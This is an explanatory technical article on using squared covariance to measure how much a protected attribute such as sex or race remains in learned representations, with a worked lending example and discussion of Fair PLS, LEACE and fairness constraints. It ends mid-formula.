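# Squared covariance as a measure of how much a protected attribute remains in a learned representation

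## What does it mean for a representation to encode a protected attribute?

Some researchers use squared covariance to measure how much of a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race, remains in a learned representation. A learned representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input and that later models use instead of the input. This measure is used in fair representation learning, a branch of algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently. Fair representation learning aims to produce representations that stay useful for prediction while containing no information about group membership. For example, De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025) built a representation in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning* by rewarding its squared covariance with the outcome of interest and penalising its squared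 covariance with the attribute.

A lender will serve as the running example. Its encoder turns each loan application (income, job history, postcode, account transactions) into a vector of numbers. One model uses the vector to predict repayment, another to set credit limits, and a third to flag fraud. Next year's models will use it too. The lender deletes the column for sex before the encoder runs.

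### Why deleting the column is not enough

Many of the remaining columns are each weakly correlated with sex. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them.

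Features that each predict a protected attribute only weakly can together predict it well. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups but with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess from one feature is right 54% of the time. With a hundred such features, independent of one another within each group, it is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred, 98%. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy grows more slowly in practice.

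The textbook calls this a redundant encoding, meaning that the other features already contain the attribute, so a classifier trained without the attribute's column can learn nearly the same function. This can happen without anyone intending it. If sex correlates with repayment in the lender's records, an encoder trained to predict repayment may become more accurate by reconstructing sex.

US courts dealt with proxies for protected attributes long before machine learning researchers did. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that hired based on diplomas and intelligence-test scores, both largely correlated with race. According to Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, the core message of the case is that using proxies for an attribute is functionally equivalent to using the attribute explicitly when the effect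 is the same.

### Notation, and six applicants

The representation is Z, a vector of d features Z₁, …, Z_d. The protected attribute is S, which equals 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, and p is the share of people with S = 1. The target Y is the outcome the lender wants to predict, here 1 if the applicant repays. A score is a model's numerical output, and the lender makes a decision by applying a cut-off to the score. Ŷ stands for either a score or a decision. A probe is a model that an auditor trains to predict S from Z, to test whether Z still contains information about S.

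The table below shows six applicants and a representation with two features. The lender's model adds the features to get a score and approves everyone who scores 5 or more. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example assumes that it does.)

| Applicant | S | Z₁ | Z₂ | Y | Score | Decision Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
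| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. The lender fails it because it approves one of two applicants with S = 1 and three of four with S = 0, a gap of 0.25. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, so parity would give a ratio of 1. Here the ratio is 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67.

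Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), instead requires Ŷ and S to be independent among people with the same value of Y. For yes-or-no decisions, this means approval rates must be equal across groups, both among people who repay and among people who do not. The lender meets this requirement because it approves everyone who repays and nobody else. Perfect prediction always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

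Computer scientists often compare the disparate impact ratio with 0.8, a figure whose legal weight is easy to overstate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) explains that the original rule covers certain employment decisions and describes what federal enforcement agencies will generally regard as evidence. The technical literature gradually extended it into a definition for any decision and any attribute. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its fair-lending rule, Regulation B, with effect from July 21, 2026, and now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Two organisations challenged the change in a Massachusetts federal court in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.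 Whichever way the courts decide, the ratio can still be used to describe outcomes.

### Why check the representation as well as the decisions?

An audit of decisions covers only the model that made them, but the lender has several models and will build more, perhaps in other departments or at other companies. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, envisioned an impartial party building the representation and vendors then building whatever classifiers they like from it alone. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, similarly distinguish a data producer from data consumers, and name loan underwriting among the areas where the consequences are severe.

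The mathematical basis for the arrangement is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(S; Z), is the average amount by which observing Z reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. If a later model computes Ŷ from Z and from nothing else that bears on S, then

I(S; Ŷ) ≤ I(S; Z).

Processing Z, whether deterministically or randomly, cannot add information about S. Among the six applicants, those with Z₁ of 3 or less have S = 1 and those with Z₁ of 4 or more have S = 0, so Z₁ alone identifies the group. The representation therefore removes all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about S, while the decisions remove 0.04 bits.

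If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left-hand side. So if Z is independent of S, every score computed from Z is also independent of S, and every decision made with a common cut-off satisfies demographic parity. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sets out this implication and a similar one for equalized odds: if Z is independent of S among people with the same Y, these decisions satisfy equalized odds.

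The inequality also works in reverse, from unequal decisions back to the representation. An auditor who knows only the lender's decisions can guess S = 0 for everyone approved and S = 1 for everyone refused. That guess is wrong for half of one group (B) and a quarter of the other (C), an average error of 0.375, against 0.5 for blind guessing. Feldman and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the disparate impact ratio is 0.8 or less, the average error can be reduced to 1/2 − β/8 or lower, where β is the disadvantaged group's approval rate. Here β = 1/2, so the threshold is 0.4375. They also proved the converse, that if someone can predict S this well from the data, some classifier on the same data would produce disparate impact.

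The guarantee fails if a later model receives the postcode again alongside Z, or if the lender sets a different cut-off for each group. It also holds only for the population in which Z and S are independent. Parikh and colleagues trained representations on data where both groups had the same rate of positive outcomes, then removed three quarters of the positive cases from one group in the test data. The models had not changed, but the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19.

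Making a representation independent of S can also make predictions worse, so finding S there does not by itself give a lender reason to remove every trace of it. When the groups' true outcome rates differ, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity must make errors, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the outcome rates. For the six applicants, that minimum is 0.25. Parikh and colleagues tested removal methods on a Taiwanese credit dataset, after removing half of one group's positive cases to widen the difference in outcome rates. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Their strongest removal method cut the best probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.52 and the parity gap from 0.07 to 0.01. It also lowered the AUROC for the credit outcome from 0.75 to 0.68 and increased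 the violation of equalized odds from 0.08 to 0.14.

### Covariance, correlation and independence

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, while covariance needs only averages. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their own means:

Cov(Z₁, S) = E[(Z₁ − E[Z₁])(S − E[S])],

where E denotes an average over the population. Treating the six applicants as the whole population, the mean of S is p = 1/3, the mean of Z₁ is 4 and the mean of Z₂ is 1.

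| Applicant | S − 1/3 | Z₁ − 4 | Product for Z₁ | Z₂ − 1 | Product for Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1/3 |
| D | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| E | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| F | −1/3 | 2 | −2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 |

So Cov(Z₁, S) = −2/3, which means that applicants with S = 1 tend to have lower values of Z₁. The covariance of Z₂ with S is zero. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of both standard deviations, so it has no units and lies between −1 and 1. For Z₁ and S, the standard deviations are 1.63 and 0.47, and the correlation is about −0.87.

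Statistical independence is a stronger condition. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probability of any value of the other. Z₂ meets this condition because half the applicants in each group have the value 0 and the other half have the value 2.

A short chain connects independence to covariance. If a feature is independent of S, it has the same distribution in both groups, and so the same average in both. Call the group averages μ₁ (for S = 1) and μ₀ (for S = 0). Because S takes only the values 0 and 1, E[Z₁S] equals pμ₁, and the overall average of Z₁ is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. Substituting these gives

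Cov(Z₁, S) = E[Z₁S] − E[Z₁]E[S] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

In the example, 1/3 × 2/3 × (2 − 5) = −2/3, which agrees with the table. As long as both groups have members, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the group averages are equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that the same equivalence holds for attributes with more than two categories if each category gets its own 0-or-1 variable. With a single variable coded 0, 1, 2, the covariance can be zero even when the group averages differ.

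Equal averages and zero covariance therefore imply each other. Independence implies both, but zero covariance does not establish independence, because distributions with the same average can still differ.

Researchers have aimed for equal group averages since the field began. Zemel and colleagues represented each person by a probability for each of several prototype individuals, and penalised the difference between the two groups' average probabilities. By the formula above, that difference is the covariance with S divided by p(1 − p). They point out that, because their classifier was linear, making these averages equal guarantees equal average predictions.

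### Presence, extraction and dependence

Researchers who write that a representation "encodes" sex may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the broadest sense, a representation Z encodes a protected attribute S if the two are not independent. This depends on the population and the encoder, regardless of how Z is later used. Parikh and colleagues define encoding this way and add that the answer depends on the dataset used for the check.

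Whether a given model can extract S is a narrower question, because it depends on what that model can compute. A scorecard that adds up weighted features may fail to recover an attribute that a neural network recovers easily. A probe's failure is therefore evidence only about models no more capable than the probe. Belrose and colleagues likewise require the family of classifiers that fails to be expressive enough relative to the model being studied.

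A model's decisions can also depend on S, but the presence of S in the representation is a poor guide to how strongly they do. On chest X-rays, Parikh and colleagues' best probe recovered the patient's sex from an ordinary model's representation with an AUROC of 0.98, yet the parity gap in that model's predictions of edema (fluid in the lungs) was 0.15. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.79 for racial composition, and the parity gap was 0.43.

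The same unequal approval rates can arise in different ways. The lender in the six-applicant example approves anyone whose Z₁ + Z₂ is at least 5. This rule matches repayment exactly, and the groups' approval rates differ because their repayment rates do. A lender that inferred sex from Z and marked women down could produce the same two rates. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the model would decide if S changed and everything else stayed fixed, a causal question that cannot be answered from the covariance between Ŷ and S.

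## How are the two squared covariances computed?

Both squared covariances come from one table, which has a row for each person, a column for each feature of Z, one for S and one for the predictions Ŷ. The first is between Z and S, and the second is between Z and Ŷ.

### The calculation

An analyst first centres the table by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. Averaging the products of centred values, as in the table for the six applicants, then gives the covariance Cov(Z_j, S) of each feature Z_j with S. A representation with d features yields d covariances, and the sum of their squares is the squared covariance:

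‖Cov(Z, S)‖² = Cov(Z₁, S)² + … + Cov(Z_d, S)².

Without squaring, covariances of 0.3 and −0.3 would cancel, even though both features differ between the groups. The six applicants' features have covariances of −2/3 and 0 with S, so their squared covariance with S is 4/9, or about 0.44.

The second number uses Ŷ in place of S. The covariances of Z₁ and Z₂ with the lender's decisions are 1/2 and 1/3, which gives 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.36. If we use the lender's scores instead, the covariances are 3.33 and 1.67 and the total is 13.9, even though the model and the applicants are the same. A published figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was computed from decisions or scores.

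In matrix notation, let Z be the centred table of features, with n rows and d columns, and let s be the centred column for S. The list of covariances is Zᵀs/n, and the squared covariance is the squared length of that list:

‖Cov(Z, S)‖² = sᵀZZᵀs / n².

Many statistics programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute a covariance. This raises the squared covariance by 44% for six people but by only 0.02% for ten thousand.

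### The same number as a distance between groups

The formula Cov(Z₁, S) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) from the previous section holds for every feature separately. If μ₁ and μ₀ now stand for the two groups' lists of feature averages, squaring and adding gives

‖Cov(Z, S)‖² = p²(1 − p)² ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²,

where ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² is the squared straight-line distance between the two averages.

Suppose the two groups are equally large, so p = 0.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.25, and their averages differ by 1 on the first feature and by 0.5 on the second. The covariances are 0.25 and 0.125, their squares are 0.0625 and 0.0156, and the sum is about 0.078. The distance formula gives the same result, because the squared distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and 0.0625 × 1.25 is about 0.078. The second feature has half the gap of the first but contributes a quarter as much, so a few large gaps can dominate the total.

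Rotating a representation mixes its features but doesn't change distances, so the squared covariance stays the same. This is convenient because the individual axes of a learned representation are often arbitrary.

When Ŷ is a yes-or-no decision, the formula also works for the second number if we replace p with the approval rate and the group averages with the averages of approved and refused applicants. The lender approves two thirds of its applicants. On Z₁, approved applicants average 4.75 and refused applicants average 2.5, a difference of 2.25, so the covariance is 2/3 × 1/3 × 2.25 = 1/2, as found above.

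### Partial least squares and Fair PLS

The practice of reporting these two numbers together comes from work on partial least squares (PLS), a method for compressing a wide table of inputs X into a few features called components. Herman Wold published an algorithm for it in 1975. Each component is a weighted sum of the input columns, t = Xw, where w is a vector of weights scaled to length one. PLS chooses the weights that give t the largest squared covariance with the outcome Y, whereas principal component analysis ignores Y and chooses the weights that give t the largest variance. Without the fixed length, multiplying all the weights by ten would raise the squared covariance.

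To find the first component, let a = XᵀY/n be the list of covariances between each centred input and Y. Then Cov(Xw, Y) = wᵀa, which is largest when w points in the same direction as a. Each input therefore gets a weight proportional to its covariance with Y. Later components solve the same problem but must also be uncorrelated with all earlier ones.

De-Diego and colleagues add a price for covariance with the protected attribute. In their method, Fair PLS, the weights of each component maximise

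Cov(Xw, Y)² − η Cov(Xw, S)²,

under the same conditions on length and correlation. In matrix form the objective is

wᵀ(XᵀYYᵀX − η XᵀSSᵀX)w / n².

The number η sets how heavily the method penalizes squared covariance with S. At η = 0 the method is ordinary PLS. At η = 1 a unit of squared covariance with S lowers the objective as much as a unit of squared covariance with Y raises it, and a very large η pushes the covariance with S towards zero.

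The six applicants show the effect if Z₁ and Z₂ serve as the raw inputs and repayment is the outcome. (Fair PLS standardises its inputs first. The table below skips that step to keep the numbers comparable with the earlier ones.)

| η | Weight on Z₁ | Weight on Z₂ | Squared covariance with Y | Squared covariance with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.072 |
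| 2 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.0007 |

As η grows, the weight moves from Z₁, which identifies the group, to Z₂, which is independent of it. The component also loses two thirds of its squared covariance with repayment, because Z₁ was the better predictor.

Algorithm 1 of the Fair PLS paper builds the components one at a time. It finds the weights w that maximise the objective, scales them to length one and computes the component t = Xw. It then subtracts from each input column the part that t predicts linearly, so that the next component will be uncorrelated with t. It repeats these steps on the resulting columns until it has k components.

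Fair PLS finds the weights by gradient steps because the usual PLS algorithm can fail once the penalty is present. That algorithm works much like the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until its direction settles on the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) In ordinary PLS no eigenvalue is negative, so this direction maximises the objective. Subtracting the penalty usually creates a negative eigenvalue, and in the example it is larger in absolute value than the positive one as soon as η exceeds 0.81. The lender wants a component that covaries strongly with Y and weakly with S, but at η = 1 the power method would settle on weights of 0.92 and −0.40, which give a squared covariance of 0.37 with S and only 0.10 with Y.

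A gradient step instead computes the direction in which the objective rises fastest,

2(XᵀYYᵀX − η XᵀSSᵀX)w / n²,

moves w a little way along it, and rescales w to length one. The paper prints this update with a minus sign, which would lower the objective, so anyone implementing the method should add the gradient. A standard eigenvalue routine would also do, provided it selects the largest eigenvalue with its sign and not the largest in absolute value.

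### One reported number from several components

Fair PLS usually produces more than one component, but De-Diego and colleagues report a single squared covariance with S for each representation and do not state how they combine the k values. Their notation suggests a sum, since the covariance of k components with S is a list of k numbers, and squaring a list usually means adding up the squares of its entries. In the two-feature example above, the sum is 0.078, the average is 0.039 and the largest single value is 0.063. A reader who wants to reproduce the published figures would have to look for the rule in the paper's public code.

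The choice matters because the number of components, k, changes with η. De-Diego and colleagues select k by cross-validation, which compares the results of several values on data held out from fitting. On the German Credit dataset, this gave 20 components at η = 0, seven at η = 1 and one at η = 2. Unlike an average, a sum can fall just because it has fewer terms, even if the remaining component is no less associated with the attribute than the others were.

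The published values also differ for what appears to be the same quantity. For Adult Income, a set of US census records, the squared covariance with sex at η = 0 is 0.135 in the experiment on representations and 0.068 in the experiment on predictions. The first value is averaged over three random splits of the data and the second over seven. The gap might come from the different splits or from a different way of combining the components.

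### Earlier limits on covariance and correlation

Methods before Fair PLS also restricted a linear association with a protected attribute. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues penalized differences between the groups' average representations. Zafar and colleagues restricted predictions instead, by limiting the covariance between S and a person's signed distance from a classifier's decision boundary.

Komiyama and colleagues (2018) limited a share of variance instead, in a method that Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, describe in detail. The method first regresses every input on S and keeps the residuals U, the part of the inputs that S does not predict linearly. It then predicts the outcome from both:

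Ŷ = αS + Uβ.

Because U is uncorrelated with S, the variance of Ŷ splits into a part due to S and a part due to U. The analyst chooses a limit r between 0 and 1 and requires

Var(αS) / Var(Ŷ) ≤ r.

For a single binary attribute, this share is the squared correlation between Ŷ and S. The covariance of Ŷ with S is αp(1 − p). Dividing its square by the product of the two variances, Var(Ŷ) and p(1 − p), gives the share, α²p(1 − p)/Var(Ŷ). The share is 0.4 for the six applicants' scores, so the lender would fail any limit below 0.4. The share relates the predictions to the attribute, whereas the second number in the Fair PLS pair relates the representation to the predictions.

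Scutari and colleagues equate r = 0 with statistical parity (also called demographic parity), though strictly it guarantees only equal average predictions. Their own method controls the same share by penalizing the coefficients of S. Scutari (2026) maintains an R package that offers both methods and the method of Zafar and colleagues.

A cruder approach is to build components without using the attribute, then discard those that correlate with it too strongly. Champion, Neagoe and colleagues did this in *Human liver microbiota modeling strategy at the early onset of fibrosis* (2023), using bacterial DNA from the livers of 82 patients in four countries. The unwanted attribute was whether a patient's cohort was from Romania or elsewhere. They dropped principal components whose correlation with cohort exceeded 0.1 in absolute value, and the remaining components retained more than 78% of the variation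 in the data.

De-Diego and colleagues credit Champion and colleagues with a somewhat different rule, which is to compute ordinary PLS components and keep those whose correlation ratio with S is below a threshold τ. The correlation ratio is the share of a component's variance that lies between the groups. For a binary attribute it equals the squared correlation, so a cut-off of 0.1 on the correlation corresponds to a cut-off of 0.01 on the ratio.

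Either rule tests components one at a time, so it can miss information about S that they carry jointly. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with S add up. Thirty components with a correlation of 0.09 each would all pass a limit of 0.1, yet a linear model using all thirty would explain 24% of the variance of S. De-Diego and colleagues object that a threshold also allows no gradual trade-off. On their synthetic dataset, the threshold removed every component when τ was below 0.2, kept six when τ was between 0.2 and 0.6, and kept all seven above that.

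Fair PLS builds on two papers with overlapping authors. *Fair Kernel Learning* (2017) added a fairness term to the objective of regression and dimension-reduction methods. *Fair Kernel Regression Through Cross-Covariance Operators* (Perez-Suay, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) developed the approach further for regression.

A method may use the word "covariance" for a different statistic. *Learning Fairer Representations with FairVIC* (Barker, Bethell and Kazakov, 2025) describes a training method for neural networks with a "covariance" term that squares each person's contribution before adding them up, so positive and negative deviations cannot cancel. If two members of the privileged group have predictions 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall average, their contributions to an ordinary covariance sum to zero, but FairVIC's term is positive. It is zero only when every member of that group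 receives the average prediction.

### Penalty and diagnostic

De-Diego and colleagues use squared covariance with S both as a penalty, to shape the representation during training, and as a diagnostic, to describe a representation that already exists. They penalise it when they fit the weights, use it again to choose the number of components, and then report it as evidence that the representation is approximately independent of the attribute.

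On the data used for fitting, a decline in the penalised quantity is close to a mathematical certainty. Write A(w) for the squared covariance of a component with Y and B(w) for its squared covariance with S. Let w be the best weights at η and w′ the best weights at a higher value η′. Because each is best at its own price,

A(w) − ηB(w) ≥ A(w′) − ηB(w′)

A(w′) − η′B(w′) ≥ A(w) − η′B(w).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (η′ − η)B(w) ≥ (η′ − η)B(w′), so B(w′) ≤ B(w). For the first component, raising η therefore cannot increase the squared covariance with S on the fitting data. This holds for any data, so a table showing that the squared covariance fell confirms that the optimiser worked.

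Measuring the same quantity on new people is more informative, because the reduction may not carry over to them. Even there, a low value is weaker evidence after penalisation than before it. Groups that differ often differ in their averages, so when a representation has been built without regard to S, a small covariance is some reason to think that the groups differ little in other ways. That inference no longer holds after penalisation, because the penalty equalises the averages directly and does nothing about differences in spread or shape, so the groups may remain easy to tell apart.

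A limit can also appear to hold because the software computes something slightly different from the theory. Scutari and colleagues found this in the experiments of Komiyama and colleagues, who had computed the residuals U with ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks coefficients towards zero and so removes too little of S. With one binary attribute, n people, a proportion p of them in one group, and a ridge penalty of λ, the residuals keep a fraction λ/(np(1 − p) + λ) of the original covariance with S. For 1,000 people in two equal groups and λ = 250, that fraction is half. The formula for the limited share includes only the term αS, so it leaves out any effect of S that reaches the predictions through U.

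A better test relies on a measure that was not used in training. De-Diego and colleagues also run such a test, training three kinds of classifier on their representations and reporting each one's accuracy and disparate impact ratio. Barker and colleagues evaluate FairVIC only with separate fairness measures, which gave conflicting results on Adult Income. The disparate impact ratio improved from 0.29 to 0.98, close to parity, but the largest gap between the groups' error rates, which equalized odds requires to be zero, grew from 0.13 to 0.30.

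## What does a value of zero, or close to zero, rule out?

A squared covariance is zero only when every feature of Z has zero covariance with S. In that case a linear model trained in the usual way learns nothing about S from Z. But a linear model's decisions and error rates can still differ between groups.

### Four equivalent conditions

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that four properties of Z and S always occur together:

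- every feature of Z has zero covariance with S;
- every group has the same average Z;
- no linear predictor of S from Z beats the best constant guess under any convex loss;
- every linear predictor computed from Z, whatever its purpose, has the same average score in every group.

(The paper uses X for the representation and Z for the attribute.) A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, b + wᵀZ. A loss measures how bad a prediction is, and it is convex if its graph never bends downwards. Squared error and the log loss that logistic regression minimises are both convex. The third property is linear guardedness.

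The formula for Cov(Z₁, S) in the first section already links zero covariance to equal averages when there are two groups. For more groups, let S_j equal 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. Then

Cov(Z_i, S_j) = E[Z_i S_j] − E[Z_i] P(S = j) = P(S = j) (E[Z_i | S = j] − E[Z_i]).

This is zero exactly when group j has the same average on feature i as the whole population. With four groups and d features there are 4d covariances to square and add. (Coding a two-group attribute this way gives two columns instead of one, which doubles the squared covariance.)

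The step from equal averages to linear guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Take any linear predictor f(Z) = b + wᵀZ and any convex loss ℓ. Among people with S = s,

E[ℓ(f(Z), s) | S = s] ≥ ℓ(E[f(Z) | S = s], s) = ℓ(b + wᵀE[Z | S = s], s) = ℓ(b + wᵀE[Z], s).

The last step replaces the group's average with the overall average, since the two are equal. The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score, b + wᵀE[Z]. Averaging over the groups shows that f does no better than that constant score.

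For the converse, suppose an auditor trains a logistic regression to predict a binary S, starting from the constant guess p for everyone. The slope of the expected log loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − S)Z] = −Cov(Z, S).

If any covariance is nonzero, the auditor can lower the loss below that of the constant guess by moving the weights slightly in the direction of Cov(Z, S). The squared covariance is the squared steepness of the loss at the point where a logistic probe starts.

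The restriction to convex losses matters because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. When the covariance is zero, logistic regression makes the same guess for everyone, so it is only as accurate as always naming the larger group. Another linear rule with a cut-off may still guess S more accurately. For a numerical attribute such as age, zero covariance guarantees only that no linear predictor has a lower squared error than always guessing the average age.

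### The smallest edit that brings the covariance to zero

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is also the name of a method for editing an existing representation. Fair PLS lowers the covariance gradually as η rises, whereas LEACE removes it in one calculation with no training loop. It has three steps after centring:

1. Whiten the representation, which means multiplying it by a matrix W that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one.
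2. Project out the directions that covary with S. For a binary attribute there is only one such direction, however many features Z has.
3. Unwhiten, which means multiplying by the inverse of W to restore the original scales and correlations.

If Σ is the covariance matrix of Z and c is the list of covariances Cov(Z, S), the whole map for a binary attribute reduces to

r(z) = z − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − E[Z])] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

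The expression cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − E[Z]) is the least-squares prediction of S from z, minus the average prediction. LEACE therefore shifts each person's representation along c in proportion to how strongly a linear regression would place that person in one group. The covariance of r(Z) with S is c − c = 0.

Many other edits also bring the covariance to zero. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of those that multiply Z by a matrix and add a constant, this edit changes Z the least, measured by average squared distance, no matter how the features are weighted.

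For the six applicants, LEACE leaves Z₂ unchanged and replaces Z₁ with 4 + ⅔(Z₂ − 1), which is 3.33 or 4.67. Z₁ then averages 4 in both groups, and the mean squared change is 2.22. Setting Z₁ to 4 for everyone would also equalise the averages, but the mean squared change would be 2.67. LEACE changes the data less because it keeps the part of Z₁ that Z₂ predicts, and Z₂ is unrelated to S.

A lender that knows each applicant's sex when it edits the representation can make an even smaller change. It subtracts the applicant's group average and adds the overall average, for a mean squared change of 2.00. The resulting values are the residuals that Komiyama and colleagues use, shifted by a constant. But the lender would need to record the sex of every future applicant.

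Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, using the language model BERT to turn each biography into a vector. After the edit, logistic regression could guess gender no better than chance, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in true-positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to that profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The edit was the same in both cases, so removing the covariance did not determine how unequal the classifier's errors would be.

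### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

The fourth property in the list above requires only that the average of f(Z) be the same in every group (*LEACE*, Definition C.1). *LEACE* describes this as statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, for every linear classifier. The definition matches demographic parity if f(Z) is a yes-or-no decision, because its average is then the approval rate. But a linear f gives a score, and applying a cut-off to the score makes the rule nonlinear, so the property doesn't guarantee equal approval rates.

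De-Diego and colleagues overlook this distinction. They define demographic parity for a binary classifier as equal positive rates, then cite Belrose and colleagues for the claim that zero covariance is equivalent to demographic parity for every linear classifier. Later they extend the guarantee to any classifier trained on the new representation. Zero covariance is not enough to justify either claim, though full independence between Z and S would be.

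Suppose a linear model's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The average scores are equal, so the covariance with S is zero. The positive rates depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Positive rate, standard deviation 1 | Positive rate, standard deviation 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
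| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 |

The disparate impact ratio is about 0.51 at a cut-off of 1 and about 0.14 at a cut-off of 2. Which group has the lower rate also depends on the cut-off, since a lenient one favours the group with the narrower spread and a strict one the group with the wider spread.

When scores are distributed less regularly, zero covariance allows almost any gap between the groups' approval rates. Suppose 99% of one group scores 1 and the remaining 1% scores −99, while the other group has the same scores with the signs reversed. Both groups average 0, so the covariance is zero, but a cut-off at 0 approves 99% of the first group and 1% of the second.

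Zero covariance guarantees equal selection rates when the two groups' score distributions can differ only by a shift. The average scores are then equal, so the distributions coincide and any shared cut-off selects the same proportion of each group. An auditor can check whether the distributions have the same shape by comparing histograms of each group's scores.

### Covariance as a stand-in for parity during training

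The same gap between scores and decisions affects an older line of work on training fair classifiers. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted to train classifiers that meet a chosen disparate impact ratio. The ratio is awkward to optimise. It stays flat while the decision boundary moves through empty space and jumps when the boundary crosses a person, and it is not a convex function of the weights. They therefore limited the covariance between S and each person's signed distance from the boundary, which for a linear classifier is simply

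(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) wᵀxᵢ,

where s̄ is the average of S and xᵢ is person i's list of inputs. This expression is linear in the weights w, so adding the limit keeps the training problem convex. In their experiments, tightening the limit gave them fine control over the ratio, often at a small cost in accuracy.

They give little theoretical support for the substitution. They say that if the positive rates are equal, the covariance will be close to zero in a large enough training set. A user of the method needs the reverse, that a covariance near zero brings the rates close together, and the bell-curve example shows that it doesn't always do so. Their own claim can also fail. Suppose one group is split evenly between distances of −1 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. Both positive rates are 50%, but the average distances are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero.

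Researchers often replace a fairness requirement with a relaxation, a version that is easier to optimise. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) found many existing relaxations unsatisfactory, because a model can satisfy the relaxed constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair".

Later in 2020, *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* explained where the approximation enters. The parity gap compares the average decision in each group, where a decision is 1 if the score f(x) is above zero and 0 otherwise. The linear relaxation replaces the decision with f(x), so it compares average scores, and the difference between them equals the covariance of f(x) with S up to a constant factor. A person whose score is far above zero therefore affects this difference more than a person whose score is just above it, although both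 receive the same decision.

The paper also describes an alternative from another article by Zafar and colleagues, which replaces the decision with min(0, f(x)). This counts everyone above the cut-off as zero, so only the distances of refused people matter. In the bell-curve example with a cut-off of 1, the group averages of this quantity are −1.08 and −1.40, so it detects a difference that the covariance misses. But with a cut-off of 0, it gives a false alarm, because the averages are −0.40 and −0.80 even though both groups have a positive rate of 50%.

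### The exact relation for yes-or-no decisions

Covariance measures the parity gap exactly if the auditor computes it from the decisions themselves. Luo and colleagues prove that when Ŷ and S both take only the values 0 and 1,

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)| = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S).

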